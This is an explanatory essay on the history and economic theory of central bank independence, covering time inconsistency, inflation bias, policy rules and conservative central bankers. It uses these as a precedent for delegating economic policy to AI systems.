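# Central bank independence as a precedent for delegating economic policy to AI systems

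## How monetary policy came to be set by independent experts

Central bank independence protects a central bank's decisions, in law and in practice, from instruction by elected politicians. In most rich democracies, a committee of appointed officials sets the interest rate, and neither the head of government nor the legislature can order the committee to change it. Few countries worked this way in the early 1980s, but Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, describes handing interest rates to unelected specialists as a practice that became ordinary over the past four decades. Morris traces the distrust of governments behind this practice to the economist David Ricardo, who warned in 1824 that a government with the power to issue paper money "would most certainly abuse it". Central bank independence is the most studied transfer of economic policy to unelected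 people, which makes it the obvious precedent for considering whether a democracy could hand economic policy to an AI system.

### What a central bank does

A central bank issues a country's money and acts as banker to the commercial banks. Monetary policy is its use of those powers to steer the economy, and in normal times it works through one price, the short-term interest rate. As Van 't Klooster explains in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), the bank moves this rate by trading low-risk assets, mostly government bonds, in the financial markets. Buying them with new money makes money more plentiful and lowers the rate, while selling them takes money out of the market and raises it.

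A central bank's interest rate decisions don't compel anyone to do anything, and most people feel their effects only indirectly. A lower rate makes loans cheaper and saving less rewarding, so households and firms borrow and spend more. Firms hire workers to meet the demand, and eventually prices rise too. A higher rate has the opposite effect. Spending falls, some companies go bankrupt, workers lose jobs, and inflation comes down. Economists call this process the transmission mechanism.

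Each step by which interest rates affect prices takes time. When borrowing becomes more expensive, a firm will usually finish the factory it has half built and shelve the next one, and contracts fix many wages and prices for about a year. Van 't Klooster cites a 2004 estimate by Christina and David Romer that a rise of one percentage point in the target rate of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cuts industrial production by 4.3% over two years. Prices do not move during those two years, then gradually fall to 6% below where they would otherwise have been. Olivier Coibion has since questioned the size of such effects, so the figures are more reliable on the order of the effects than on their size. The harm from a rate rise comes long before the benefit, which may well arrive after an election.

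The choice is also political, because someone loses either way. After the 2016 Brexit referendum, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. Its unelected committee could raise rates, or it could tolerate the inflation and protect employment. It chose to tolerate the inflation, arguing that raising rates would put another 250,000 people out of work.

### Goals and instruments

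Economists describe such arrangements as a principal delegating a task to an agent that has interests or information of its own. (This use of "agent" is unrelated to the software industry's "AI agents".) Here the principal is the elected government or legislature, and the agent is the central bank. The law gives the bank a set of goals and limits, called its mandate. The relationship is awkward because the principal cannot easily judge the agent by results. High inflation this year may come from a bad decision two years ago, or from an oil shock that nobody could have foreseen.

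*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence when it may set the final aims of policy, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it may choose the means, such as the interest rate, to reach aims that others have set. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither. The paper concludes that a central bank should choose its instruments and that elected politicians should choose its goals.

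The line between setting the goal and pursuing it is less clear in practice than on paper. Van 't Klooster points out that most mandates are vague. The Bank of Japan's, for example, is simply "price stability". If the law doesn't say more, the bank has to decide whether that means inflation of zero or two per cent, over how many years to achieve it, and how many job losses to accept. A government that writes a vague mandate can therefore give away the choice of goal without meaning to.

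### What each country delegated, and what it kept

The Federal Reserve was originally created to prevent banking panics rather than to fight inflation, according to Money and Banking's *A primer on central bank independence* (2015). U.S. Congress' *Federal Reserve Act* (1913) delegated lending to commercial banks, and the rates on that lending, to a set of regional reserve banks under a board in Washington. The Secretary of the Treasury automatically chaired the board and had control wherever its powers appeared to conflict with the Secretary's own. The five appointed members were protected by ten-year terms, and the president could remove them only "for cause". According to Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law*, legislators chose staggered ten-year terms so that no president could appoint every governor within two terms of office.

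In 1935, Congress made the Federal Reserve Board more independent of the administration. Richardson, Komai and Gou recount in *Banking Act of 1935* that the Roosevelt administration's first draft of the bill would have let the president replace four of the seven board members at any time and for any reason. Bankers, business leaders and economists protested, and the Senate rewrote the bill. The final Act removed the Treasury Secretary from the board and lengthened the members' terms to fourteen years.

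Even so, within seven years the Federal Reserve had given up control of interest rates. In April 1942, at the Treasury's request, it promised to hold the rate on short-term government bills at 3/8 of 1%, and it capped long-term bonds at 2.5%, so that the government could borrow cheaply for the war. To hold those rates it had to buy whatever bonds investors wanted to sell, creating money whether it wanted to or not. Romero describes what followed in *The Treasury-Fed Accord*. Consumer prices rose 17.6% in the year to June 1947 and 9.5% in the year after. President Truman wanted to keep holding rates down to protect the value of war bonds. By February 1951, with the country at war in Korea, inflation was running at an annualised 21%. Truman called the whole rate-setting committee to the White House and then announced that it had pledged its support. The committee had made no such pledge, and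 Marriner Eccles, a former chairman still on the board, released its own account of the meeting without consulting his colleagues.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve ended their quarrel in March 1951 with an agreement they call the Accord. Its public text is a single sentence that promises to finance the government while minimizing "monetization of the public debt", meaning the payment of the state's debts with new money (Truman Library, 1951). The Federal Reserve regained control of the interest rate, and the Treasury kept managing the debt. Congress had not changed the law, so the same statute allowed the central bank either to accept the Treasury's rate or to set its own. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a central bank's independence from its statute.

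West Germany's central bank went further, for reasons that had little to do with economic theory. The Allied occupation authorities created its predecessor in 1948, and the Bundesbank's *The Central Bank Council fifty years ago* (1998) credits the Americans with most of that body's freedom from instruction by German agencies. The autonomy survived when German politicians wrote their own law in 1957. *A State Within the State?* (Berger and de Haan, 1997) attributes this mainly to an unresolved dispute over federalism, and partly to public opinion and political instability. The law gave the new Bundesbank the task of "the preservation of the value of German currency" (quoted in Country Studies' *The Bundesbank*) and freed it from the federal government's instructions. The bank had to support the government's general economic policy only when doing so did not conflict with protecting the currency's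 value. Debelle and Fischer thought the Bundesbank had very little accountability, since it did not have to explain itself to the legislature.

The inflation of the 1970s turned this unusual German arrangement into a model. Debelle and Fischer report that American inflation was 9.7% at the start of 1974 and 12.1% at the start of 1980, while German inflation was 6.9% and 5.9% when the country's own disinflations began in 1973 and 1981. The Bundesbank's share of the credit is debatable, since the political scientist Peter Hall gave at least as much to Germany's centralised wage bargaining. But Germany's record was still admirable, and after 1977 there was also a theory to help explain it, that elected governments struggle to make a believable promise of low inflation.

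New Zealand was the first country to deliberately build a central bank around these ideas. Roger Douglas, its finance minister in the later 1980s, wanted to "Muldoon-proof" the Reserve Bank, a reference to Robert Muldoon, the previous prime minister, who had also been his own finance minister. Te Ara's *Legislating for independence* reports that a fistfight was threatened between Treasury and Reserve Bank officials during the drafting. The designers admired the Bundesbank's inflation record but disliked its lack of accountability, so they tried to create a central bank that would match that record and also be accountable.

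Section 8 of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989, in the reprint from New Zealand Legislation (2009), gave the bank one primary function, stability in the general level of prices. Under section 9, the minister and the incoming governor agreed on policy targets in writing, and the minister published them and laid them before parliament. The governor then chose the means, and at least every six months had to publish the bank's plans, the reasons for them and a review of the previous period. The first target was inflation of 0–2% by December 1992, and a governor who missed it risked dismissal. Section 12 let the government override the price stability goal by directing the bank to pursue another economic objective for up to twelve months at a time, provided that it published the order. Douglas wanted no politician to be able to interfere "without facing the full force of public scrutiny".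 The bank mostly hit its targets, although, according to Te Ara, inflation had already dropped below 5% before the new framework began.

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set out the design of the European Central Bank, which would run a common currency for several countries. *Strategy and Tactics of Monetary Policy*, a paper from the same conference as Debelle and Fischer's, treats the Bundesbank as the natural model for the new bank. The treaty made price stability the bank's first objective and support for the Union's general economic policies its second. In one respect it delegated more than New Zealand had, because the bank decides for itself what "price stability" means, without a number from a minister. Governments kept control of appointments and the power to amend the treaty, which requires the agreement of every member state. According to the Bundesbank (2002), it has had no independent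 power over monetary policy since 1 January 1999 and has only taken part in the decisions of the European Central Bank's Governing Council.

In May 1997, days after Labour won the general election, Britain's new Chancellor of the Exchequer, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank of England responsibility for interest rates with immediate effect. Under his statement, archived by the UK Debt Management Office, the government would still set the inflation target and the Bank would set rates to meet it. The target was 2.5%, and Brown told parliament the next month that a miss of one percentage point in either direction would require an open letter (Hansard, 1997). Some newspapers complained that a bank that could not choose its own target was not properly independent. The Governor, Eddie George, disagreed. According to Bank of England minutes, he told the Bank's directors that setting the target was a political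 responsibility and that meeting it was the technical part.

The *Bank of England Act 1998* put the Bank's independence into law by ending the Treasury's power to give it directions on monetary policy, though a Bank of England summary of the law lists a reserve power for the Treasury to give orders in "extreme economic circumstances". The Act made price stability the Bank's first objective and, subject to that, support for the government's economic policy its second. Gordon Brown, the Chancellor, had at first wanted the Federal Reserve's objectives, but the final wording deliberately follows the Maastricht Treaty, according to Bank Underground's *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025). The Treasury still defines price stability, and section 12 of the Act, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Specification of matters relevant to objectives* (1998), requires it to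 do so at least once a year. The Act gave decisions on interest rates to a committee of nine, four of them appointed by the Chancellor. A Treasury observer may speak at its meetings but not vote.

### Advising and deciding

Until 1997, the Governor of the Bank of England advised the Chancellor, who set interest rates. The two met every month, and The Independent listed the end of those meetings among the main reforms. The Bank kept much the same staff and forecasts after the reforms, but the Chancellor no longer had to act for its judgment on interest rates to take effect.

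The same institution can decide some matters and only advise on others. New Zealand's Act let the Reserve Bank decide interest rates, but the bank could only advise on the choice of an exchange-rate system, and the minister could direct its dealings in foreign currency. However, if the governor judged that a direction was inconsistent with price stability, the bank could decline to follow it until the government issued a formal override.

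People and AI systems can divide the work of designing economic rules in the same way, with people choosing the objective and the system working out the rule. Such a system is a trained model that proposes or sets a table of tax brackets, an interest rate or a formula linking it to inflation, or a formula for allocating some resource. Researchers have built early versions. The objective might be the highest total income compatible with a certain limit on inequality. People either train a model to pursue the objective, for example by having it try many rules in a simulated economy and reinforcing the ones that score well, or prompt a general-purpose language model with the objective and the relevant data.

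An AI system advises when a ministry can adopt, change or reject the tax brackets it proposes, and decides when its output binds taxpayers or banks without further human action. The law does not always show which is happening. An official who signs every proposal because nobody has the time or ability to check it has handed over the decision, even if the law gives it to the official. The Federal Reserve's legal and actual power differed in the same way in the 1940s.

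Many of the reasons for trusting a central bank might also be reasons for trusting an AI system, as a remark by the economist Robert Hall suggests. Commenting on Debelle and Fischer's paper in 1994, Hall observed that economic theory does not distinguish between giving central bankers independence with the right incentives and treating them as "technicians, charged with maximizing the objective function we assign them". A trained model fits the second description more literally than any banker has. But much of what shielded monetary policy between 1913 and 1998 was not part of any objective function, such as long terms of office, a minister's obligation to publish an override, and a board member's willingness to contradict a president in public. Some of these protections may have existed only to manage human weakness, in which case an AI system could do without them, but the others would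 need substitutes.

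## Why governments struggle to promise low inflation, and what a fixed rule would cost

Some of the protections around central banks guard against human weakness, but the best-known argument for them, which dates from 1977, applies even to officials who have no weaknesses. Before then, economists who wanted central banks to follow a rule struggled to answer the objection that officials with a free hand could adopt any good policy a rule prescribed, and could still do something else when circumstances changed. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* calls this the "apparent dominance of discretion". Discretion here means choosing the best policy afresh in each period, taking the public's expectations as given. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that discretion can go wrong even when officials want exactly what the public wants and know exactly how the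 economy works.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Suppose a society would be better off if nobody built on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, flood defences are worth their cost. The government can announce that it will never pay for the defences, but anyone who understands its position will expect it to build them once people have moved in. So people build the houses, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees. Kydland and Prescott give patents as a second example. The prospect of a monopoly encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

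Both are cases of time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The cause is that people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. Let d₁ and d₂ be the public's decisions in two successive periods, p₂ the government's policy in the second, and S the welfare of society. The best plan chooses p₂ so that

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂p₂) + (∂d₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂d₁ + (∂S/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂d₁)] = 0.

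The last term captures the effect of second-period policy on first-period behaviour, such as the decision to build a house. By the second period, that behaviour has already happened. An official who then chooses the best policy from that point on drops the last term and sets only the first two to zero. This generally gives a different policy, and the public anticipates it.

Kydland and Prescott stress that their case for removing policymakers' discretion does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not require conflict between citizens either. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes that a better policymaker, human or artificial, would solve the problem, because the argument already assumes accurate forecasts and faithful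 pursuit of the public's objective.

### How the inflation bias arises

Kydland and Prescott applied this reasoning to inflation, and *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) developed it into an explanation of why governments inflate. Both papers use unemployment, but the version here uses output and follows the notation of *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (Persson and Tabellini, 2024).

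Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people and produce more. If prices rise just as fast as everyone expected, nothing happens to output. In symbols,

x = θ + (π − πe) − ε,

where x is output, π is inflation and πe is the inflation that the public expected. The natural level of output, θ, is what the economy produces when nobody is surprised. The supply shock, ε, is an event such as a jump in the price of oil, which cuts output when it is positive and averages zero over time. Society's loss is

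½[(π − π*)² + λ(x − x*)²],

where π* is the best rate of inflation, x* is the best level of output, and λ is the weight that society puts on output relative to inflation.

The problem comes from the gap between the best level of output and the natural one, k = x* − θ. Barro and Gordon assume that the gap is positive because income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than is efficient. A government might close the gap by reforming taxes and benefits, but Barro and Gordon assume that some of it will remain because the state has to raise money.

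Events happen in a fixed order. The public forms its expectation, the shock arrives, and the policymaker sees the shock and chooses inflation. With πe already settled, the policymaker minimises the loss by choosing π so that

(π − π*) + λ(π − πe − ε − k) = 0,

which gives

π = [π* + λ(πe + k + ε)] / (1 + λ).

The public can work this out too. If people's expectations are right on average, πe must equal the average of the right-hand side, and solving for πe gives πe = π* + λk. The extra term, λk, is the inflation bias. Output still averages θ, so society bears the higher inflation with no gain in output.

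Suppose the best inflation rate is 2%, λ is 0.5, k is 2 and, for now, there are no shocks. If the public believes a promise of 2% inflation and the government keeps it, the loss is 1.00. But if the government breaks its promise and chooses 2.67%, output rises by 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.67. Knowing this, the public would not expect 2%. If it expected 2.67%, the government would choose 2.89%. Expected and actual inflation match only at 3%, where the government no longer gains from a surprise and the loss is 1.50.

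If the government keeps its promise and delivers 2% inflation when the public expects 3%, output falls one point below its natural level and the loss rises to 2.25. A government can therefore sincerely want low inflation and still find, every year, that lowering inflation would increase that year's loss.

This gave economists a new account of the 1970s. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), it explained why inflation stayed high in so many countries while their governments kept declaring that they would reduce it. It also moved attention from single decisions to the institutions in which officials make them. However, the loss formula assumes that inflation is harmful in itself, and Barro and Gordon admit that economists lacked "convincing arguments to explain why inflation is very costly".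 The direction of the bias doesn't depend on that assumption, but its size and the harm it does both depend on the weights in the formula.

### What a fixed rule costs

The obvious remedy is commitment, which means binding the policymaker in advance so that the public can rely on the policy. The simplest way to do this is with a policy rule, a formula fixed beforehand. The simplest rule would hold inflation at 2% whatever happens. This would remove the inflation bias, but it would also stop the policymaker from cushioning the economy against shocks.

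Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 1.5 if inflation did not move, as under the fixed rule. Under discretion, the policymaker lets inflation rise by half a point, and output falls by only 1. This difference matters more when shocks are typically larger, as measured by their variance, σ². The table gives the average loss in the example economy.

| Policy | Average inflation | Expected loss | Loss if σ² = 3 | Loss if σ² = 9 |
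|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 3% | ½[λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ)] | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Inflation fixed at 2% | 2% | ½λ(k² + σ²) | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Best rule that responds to shocks | 2% | ½[λk² + λσ²/(1 + λ)] | 1.50 | 2.50 |

Compared with the best rule, discretion increases the loss by ½λ²k² because of the inflation bias, and the fixed rule increases it by ½λ²σ²/(1 + λ) because of its rigidity. The fixed rule therefore beats discretion only if σ² is below (1 + λ)k², which is 6 in this economy. The fixed rule is better if the variance is 3, but discretion is better if it is 9, despite the inflation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences similarly warns that rules used in practice to fix inflation or the exchange rate may let output fluctuate so much that discretion would have been preferable.

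The best rule sets inflation at π* + λε/(1 + λ), which responds to shocks exactly as a discretionary policymaker would, but without the inflation bias. This rule is hard to write into law. Persson and Tabellini observe that supply shocks and the natural level of output may only have a clear meaning inside a particular economic model, and economists disagree about the model. A government that wanted more inflation could always claim there had been a bad shock, and no court could prove otherwise. This is one reason Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for everyone to notice when a policymaker broke them. A government might now publish a complicated rule as computer code for outsiders to check, but they would still have to agree on the size of the shock to feed into it. Delegation to an independent central bank is an attempt to keep average inflation low while still responding to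 shocks.

### Rules that economists have proposed

Proposals for monetary rules are older than the theory of time inconsistency. In 1936 Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, described the choice as one between rules and authorities, and argued that free enterprise needs "definite, stable, legislative rules of the game as to money". He saw the appeal of fixing the quantity of money but worried about sudden changes in how quickly people spend it, so he preferred a rule that would stabilise a price index.

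From 1960, Milton Friedman campaigned for a rule under which the stock of money would grow by the same percentage every year, in booms and slumps. He argued that because monetary policy works with long and uncertain delays, a central bank that tries to fight a recession may end up stimulating the recovery instead. Kydland and Prescott distinguished their argument from his, since theirs holds even if officials know the delays perfectly. They still thought that constant money growth and constant tax rates were the safer course until economists understood the business cycle better.

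The best-known rule today comes from John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, who published it in 1993. It sets the central bank's interest rate, i, by the formula

i = π + 2 + ½(π − 2) + ½y,

where y is the percentage by which output exceeds its natural level. When inflation is 2% and output is at its natural level, the rate is 4%. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by one and a half points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation. Inflation of 10% would mean an interest rate of 16%.

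McCallum (1996), in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, compared Taylor's rule with what central banks had done in the 1970s. From the start of 1974 until late 1980, the rule called for an American interest rate at least three percentage points above the actual one, and for a while in early 1980 the gap exceeded ten points. In Britain the gap was even larger. McCallum concluded that the rule would almost certainly have prevented the inflation of that decade. The economist Athanasios Orphanides later disputed this, because the comparison uses output figures that statisticians had corrected after the fact. He argued that a central bank applying the rule to the figures it had at the time would have done worse.

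Sensible rules can also conflict. McCallum's alternative to Taylor's rule steers the growth of total spending by controlling how much money the central bank issues. For Britain between 1988 and 1990, it called for much tighter policy, while Taylor's did not. McCallum thought most observers would say in hindsight that policy had been too loose. A legislature binding its central bank to a formula would have to choose between such rules before knowing which would work better.

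Members of the United States Congress have tried more than once to constrain monetary policy by law. In the 1920s James Strong, a representative from Kansas, proposed a law directing the Federal Reserve to stabilise prices. Benjamin Strong, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and was no relation, doubted that the Federal Reserve could guarantee stable prices, and the bill failed. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and tax rules that took effect only after two years, which would make discretion "all but impossible". In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a milder bill that would have required the Federal Reserve to publish a rule for its interest rate and explain how it differed from Taylor's. The Federal Reserve could still have departed from its rule if it gave reasons. The Senate passed neither that bill nor a second version that the House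 approved in 2017.

According to a Hoover Institution discussion of central bank strategy, Taylor has often said that his rule is meant to anchor a strategy, and that central banks should explain their departures from it rather than follow it mechanically. Used this way, the rule lets the public check a central bank's decisions against it but does not bind the bank. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, proposes that Congress fix the objective instead, by naming a price index and giving the Federal Reserve the technical task of keeping the index's growth at or near zero. The Federal Reserve would then have to work out how to set the interest rate.

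### Why rules break when the economy changes

Friedman's rule depends on a stable demand for money. Total spending equals the quantity of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times the average dollar changes hands in a year. If velocity is steady, money growth of 4% produces spending growth of 4%. But if frightened households decide to hold more cash, velocity drops, and so does spending unless the central bank supplies the extra money, which the rule forbids. *Using Monetary Control to Dampen the Business Cycle* (1983) listed the volatility of velocity first among the main features of America's postwar business cycles.

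The comparison in *Using Monetary Control to Dampen the Business Cycle* is with the volatility of money growth, the only one of the two that Friedman's rule would steady. In a defence of the rule discussed on the blog Uneasy Money, Josh Hendrickson accepts that at any given time it would probably leave the economy with either too much cash or too little.

A deeper difficulty is that changing a policy can alter the relationships it relies on. Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. Statistics from the 1950s and 1960s seemed to show that a country could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but people in those decades had little reason to expect much inflation. Once governments tried to use the relationship, people came to expect more inflation, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

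Kydland and Prescott calculated what happens when officials keep updating their models. The officials estimate how the public behaves and choose the best policy given that behaviour. The public then adapts to the new policy, so the officials estimate again. In most of the examples, this process settled on the inferior discretionary policy. In some it never settled, and the attempts at stabilisation made the economy less stable. A government that kept retraining an AI system on fresh data, and each time asked it for the best policy given current behaviour, would be following the same procedure.

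Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, identified a related problem. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. In the 1970s the Bank tried to slow the growth of money by penalising commercial banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. The banks arranged some of their customers' borrowing in forms that the money statistics did not count. Measured money grew more slowly, but it became a worse guide to how much credit people were getting.

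Taylor's rule does not rely on money statistics, but it assumes a fixed value for the natural real interest rate, which is the rate, after inflation, that keeps output at its natural level. The 2 in the formula is this assumed value. Persson and Tabellini report that estimates of the natural rate fell considerably after the 2008 financial crisis and even turned negative. If the true rate is −1, a central bank that still uses 2 will set its interest rate three percentage points too high.

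Forecasts can fail as badly as fixed numbers. Blinder (2024) writes that supply shocks and "only a dim memory of a reliable Phillips curve" (the relationship between inflation and unemployment) handicapped the Federal Reserve in the early 2020s. A central bank that distrusts its forecasts might wait until inflation appears before raising rates. The usual objection is that rate changes take so long to work that such a bank will always be late.

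McCallum instead concludes from this uncertainty that it would be a mistake to derive a rule from any one model. There are "dozens or perhaps hundreds" of competing accounts of how monetary policy affects output in the short run, and the evidence rules out few of them. McCallum and Taylor designed their rules to work reasonably well in many models, accepting that they would be ideal in none. This protects against choosing the wrong model, but probably not against a change that none of the models account for.

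### Could a central bank simply decline to inflate?

In the theory of the inflation bias, the policymaker tries to raise output through inflation even though everyone, including the policymaker, understands that this is futile on average. Alan Blinder and Bennett McCallum both found this implausible. Blinder (1997), in *What Central Bankers Could Learn from Academics*, drew on his experience on the Federal Reserve's board to argue that academics should pay more attention to how monetary policy works in practice. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, sum up Blinder and McCallum's objection by asking why the central banker should be less rational than the public.

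*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that a central bank can avoid the inflation bias without anything binding it, because average inflation and the response to shocks are separate choices. McCallum later explained that such a bank would like lower unemployment but knows the public's expectations will not be systematically wrong, so it acts as if it could not surprise anyone, while still responding to shocks. In the example economy, this bank would follow the best rule and achieve a loss of 1.50 instead of 2.00.

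Mervyn King, then the Bank of England's chief economist, reached the same conclusion by a different route. He assumed that central banks have no wish to push unemployment below its natural rate, which amounts to setting k at zero. McCallum thought this unrealistic, and believed that the Federal Reserve would prefer unemployment of 4–4.5% to 5.5–6% if no inflation followed. If McCallum is right, the temptation to push unemployment lower is always there, and the bank has to resist it every time.

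Kydland and Prescott had already offered a partial reply. In their account, the policymaker does consider the whole future but has no mechanism to make future policymakers take account of how their choices affect expectations today. A governor who decides to be restrained cannot make that decision for a successor, and the public may be setting wages that will last into the successor's term. Restraint also leads to high losses until people believe in it. For example, delivering 2% inflation to a public that expects 3% produces a loss of 2.25.

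Reputation may supply part of the missing mechanism. In the example, breaking a trusted promise of 2% inflation reduces this year's loss by 0.33. If the public then expects 3% for next year, and trusts the promise again only after that, next year's loss rises by 0.50. A policymaker who gives next year's loss more than two-thirds of the weight of this year's will keep the promise, but one who faces an election in between may not. The temptation to break the promise is stronger in the model in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983). In that model, the fear of losing credibility can enforce some low-inflation rules but generally not the ideal one, and the more the policymaker discounts the future, the closer the result is to the one under discretion.

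The historical evidence is inconclusive. The low interest rates of the 1970s fit the theory that policymakers are tempted to inflate, but they also fit McCallum's suggestion that important central banks had not yet concluded that inflation depended on monetary policy. American inflation then fell in the 1980s without any new law to bind the Federal Reserve, which favours Blinder and McCallum. Persson and Tabellini, who work within the theory, allow that central banks may have since learned to aim for output close to its natural level, but they add that political pressure could bring the old problem back.

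The theory is also open to challenge because it assumes that people anticipate what the government will do. Whittaker (2001) argues that people would need too much data to learn to forecast inflation efficiently in any realistic time. If they extrapolate from past inflation instead, the time inconsistency disappears, because a central bank that inflates today raises expectations tomorrow, and concern for its reputation is enough to make it choose the best policy. Kydland and Prescott had anticipated such doubts and replied that their argument requires only that people have some idea of how policy will respond to events, such as a guess that taxes will fall in a recession.

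Even if the objection is right, some of the case for independence still holds. McCallum bases his case on the fact that interest rates affect output before they affect prices. Since a rate cut brings its benefits first, an impatient policymaker will inflate too much, whether or not the public foresees it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, commitment is useful even to a central bank with no inflation bias on average. When a shock pushes inflation up, the bank can bring it down with less unemployment if people believe that it will keep inflation low in future.

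The simple inflation bias is thus a more convincing description of a finance minister before an election than of an experienced central banker with a long term. Blinder and McCallum's objection weakens the claim that every policymaker with discretion must inflate, but it does less to show that a government could make the public believe its promise not to inflate.

### When the public expects too little inflation

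At very low interest rates, the credibility problem reverses. A central bank cannot push its interest rate far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to keep money in a bank, but in a deep slump even a rate of zero may be too high. Borrowers care about the real rate, which is the interest rate minus the inflation they expect. When the interest rate is already at zero, the central bank can lower the real rate only by persuading people that prices will rise faster.

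To do so it would have to promise more inflation than it normally wants, and to deliver it after the slump has ended. Paul Krugman pointed out in the late 1990s, when Japan was in this position, that such a promise is hard to believe. Once the economy recovers, the bank will prefer to return to its usual low inflation. The public foresees this, so it expects low inflation and goes on saving. A reputation for being tough on inflation, which is useful in ordinary times, makes the promise even harder to believe.

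Persson and Tabellini put both problems into one model. Demand is normal most of the time, but with some probability it falls so far that the interest rate hits zero. A central bank that can commit does best by running inflation somewhat above π* in normal times. This does some harm, but it raises expected inflation and so makes the slumps less severe. A bank with discretion ignores that benefit because it takes expectations as given. Ignoring it lowers inflation, while the temptation to stimulate output still raises it, so average inflation may be too high or too low.

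They illustrate the model with a best inflation rate of 2%, a one-in-four chance of interest rates hitting zero, and a natural real interest rate of −3% in a slump. The right target for normal times is then about 2.5%. If the bank does not want to push output above its natural level, their equations imply that the public will expect inflation of about 1.3% under discretion and 2.3% under the best commitment. An inflation bias of about 0.6 percentage points would make the two errors cancel out. The model is very simple, with slumps that strike at random and do not persist, so these figures are better evidence that the two problems can offset each other than of how high a target should be.

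The Federal Reserve tried to make a promise of this kind in August 2020. After years of inflation below 2%, it announced that it would aim for 2% on average, and so would accept a period above that. Persson and Tabellini note that it never said how many years the average would cover. When supply shocks then drove inflation up, investors could not tell whether the Federal Reserve was carrying out its strategy or had misjudged the economy and was reacting too late.

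## Conservative central bankers and performance contracts

A government that cannot trust itself to keep inflation low can hand monetary policy to someone with different incentives. It might appoint an official who dislikes inflation more than the public does, or one who shares the public's preferences but is penalized for inflation. Either way, the official can still respond to economic shocks, which a fixed rule does not allow.

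The example economy from the previous section shows how well each design works. Its best inflation rate is 2%, the weight λ on output is 0.5, the gap k between the best and the natural level of output is 2, and supply shocks have a variance of 3. Discretion produces an average loss of 2.00, and the best possible rule produces 1.50.

### Appointing someone who dislikes inflation

The economist Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Such a central banker is called "conservative", regardless of party politics.

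In the example, such a banker gives output a weight b that is lower than society's 0.5. The banker still has discretion and would still like to surprise the public, but the temptation is weaker, so the inflation bias shrinks from λk to bk. The drawback is that the banker also does too little to cushion the economy against shocks. Society's average loss is

½[λk² + b²k² + σ²(λ + b²)/(1 + b)²].

The second term is the cost of the remaining inflation bias, which falls as b falls. The third is the cost of shocks, which is lowest when b equals λ. The best compromise satisfies

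k²b(1 + b)³ = σ²(λ − b),

which gives a weight of about 0.16. Average inflation is then 2.32% and the loss is about 1.64. After an oil shock of 1.5, this banker lets inflation rise by 0.21 points and output falls by 1.29, compared with 0.5 and 1 under the best rule.

Rogoff found that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who cared only about inflation would hold it at 2% whatever happened, which amounts to the fixed rule and gives the same loss of 1.75. Giving that banker a little concern for output would soften the effect of every shock and barely raise average inflation. If a banker shared society's preferences, a little more dislike of inflation would reduce the inflation bias and barely worsen the response to shocks. The best banker is therefore always between these two, and should be less conservative when the economy is more volatile. If the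 variance of shocks were 9, the best weight on output would be 0.26 and average inflation would be 2.53%.

It is hard to tell who is conservative in this sense. Canzoneri, Nolan and Yates (1996), in *Feasible Mechanisms for Achieving Monetary Stability*, point out that candidates for the job may want to appear conservative, and that incumbents almost certainly want to look tough to hold down the public's expectations. They were therefore unsure whether any government had really used Rogoff's solution.

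Letting a conservative banker choose the goal also carries a risk. The economist Carl Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, observed that Rogoff's argument applies to the banker too. If society does better by delegating to someone more conservative than itself, the banker would do better by delegating to someone more conservative still. A central bank that picks its own measure of performance therefore ends up giving no weight to unemployment, even if monetary policy strongly affects it. Walsh thought this might help explain why so many central bankers were asking for mandates confined to inflation.

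In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed a way to make a conservative central banker more flexible after large shocks. The government appoints the banker but can override the banker's decisions by accepting a penalty. Suppose that the penalty is 0.5, in the same units as the loss, and that the public still expects inflation of 2.32%. In a year without shocks, an override would reduce the government's loss by only 0.15 before the penalty, so the banker can ignore the threat. After a supply shock of 3, the banker would like inflation of 2.74% and the government would like 3.77%. Overriding the banker's preferred rate would then reduce the government's loss by 0.80, which is more than the penalty. The banker therefore chooses 2.96%, which is just high enough that the government gains nothing by overriding.

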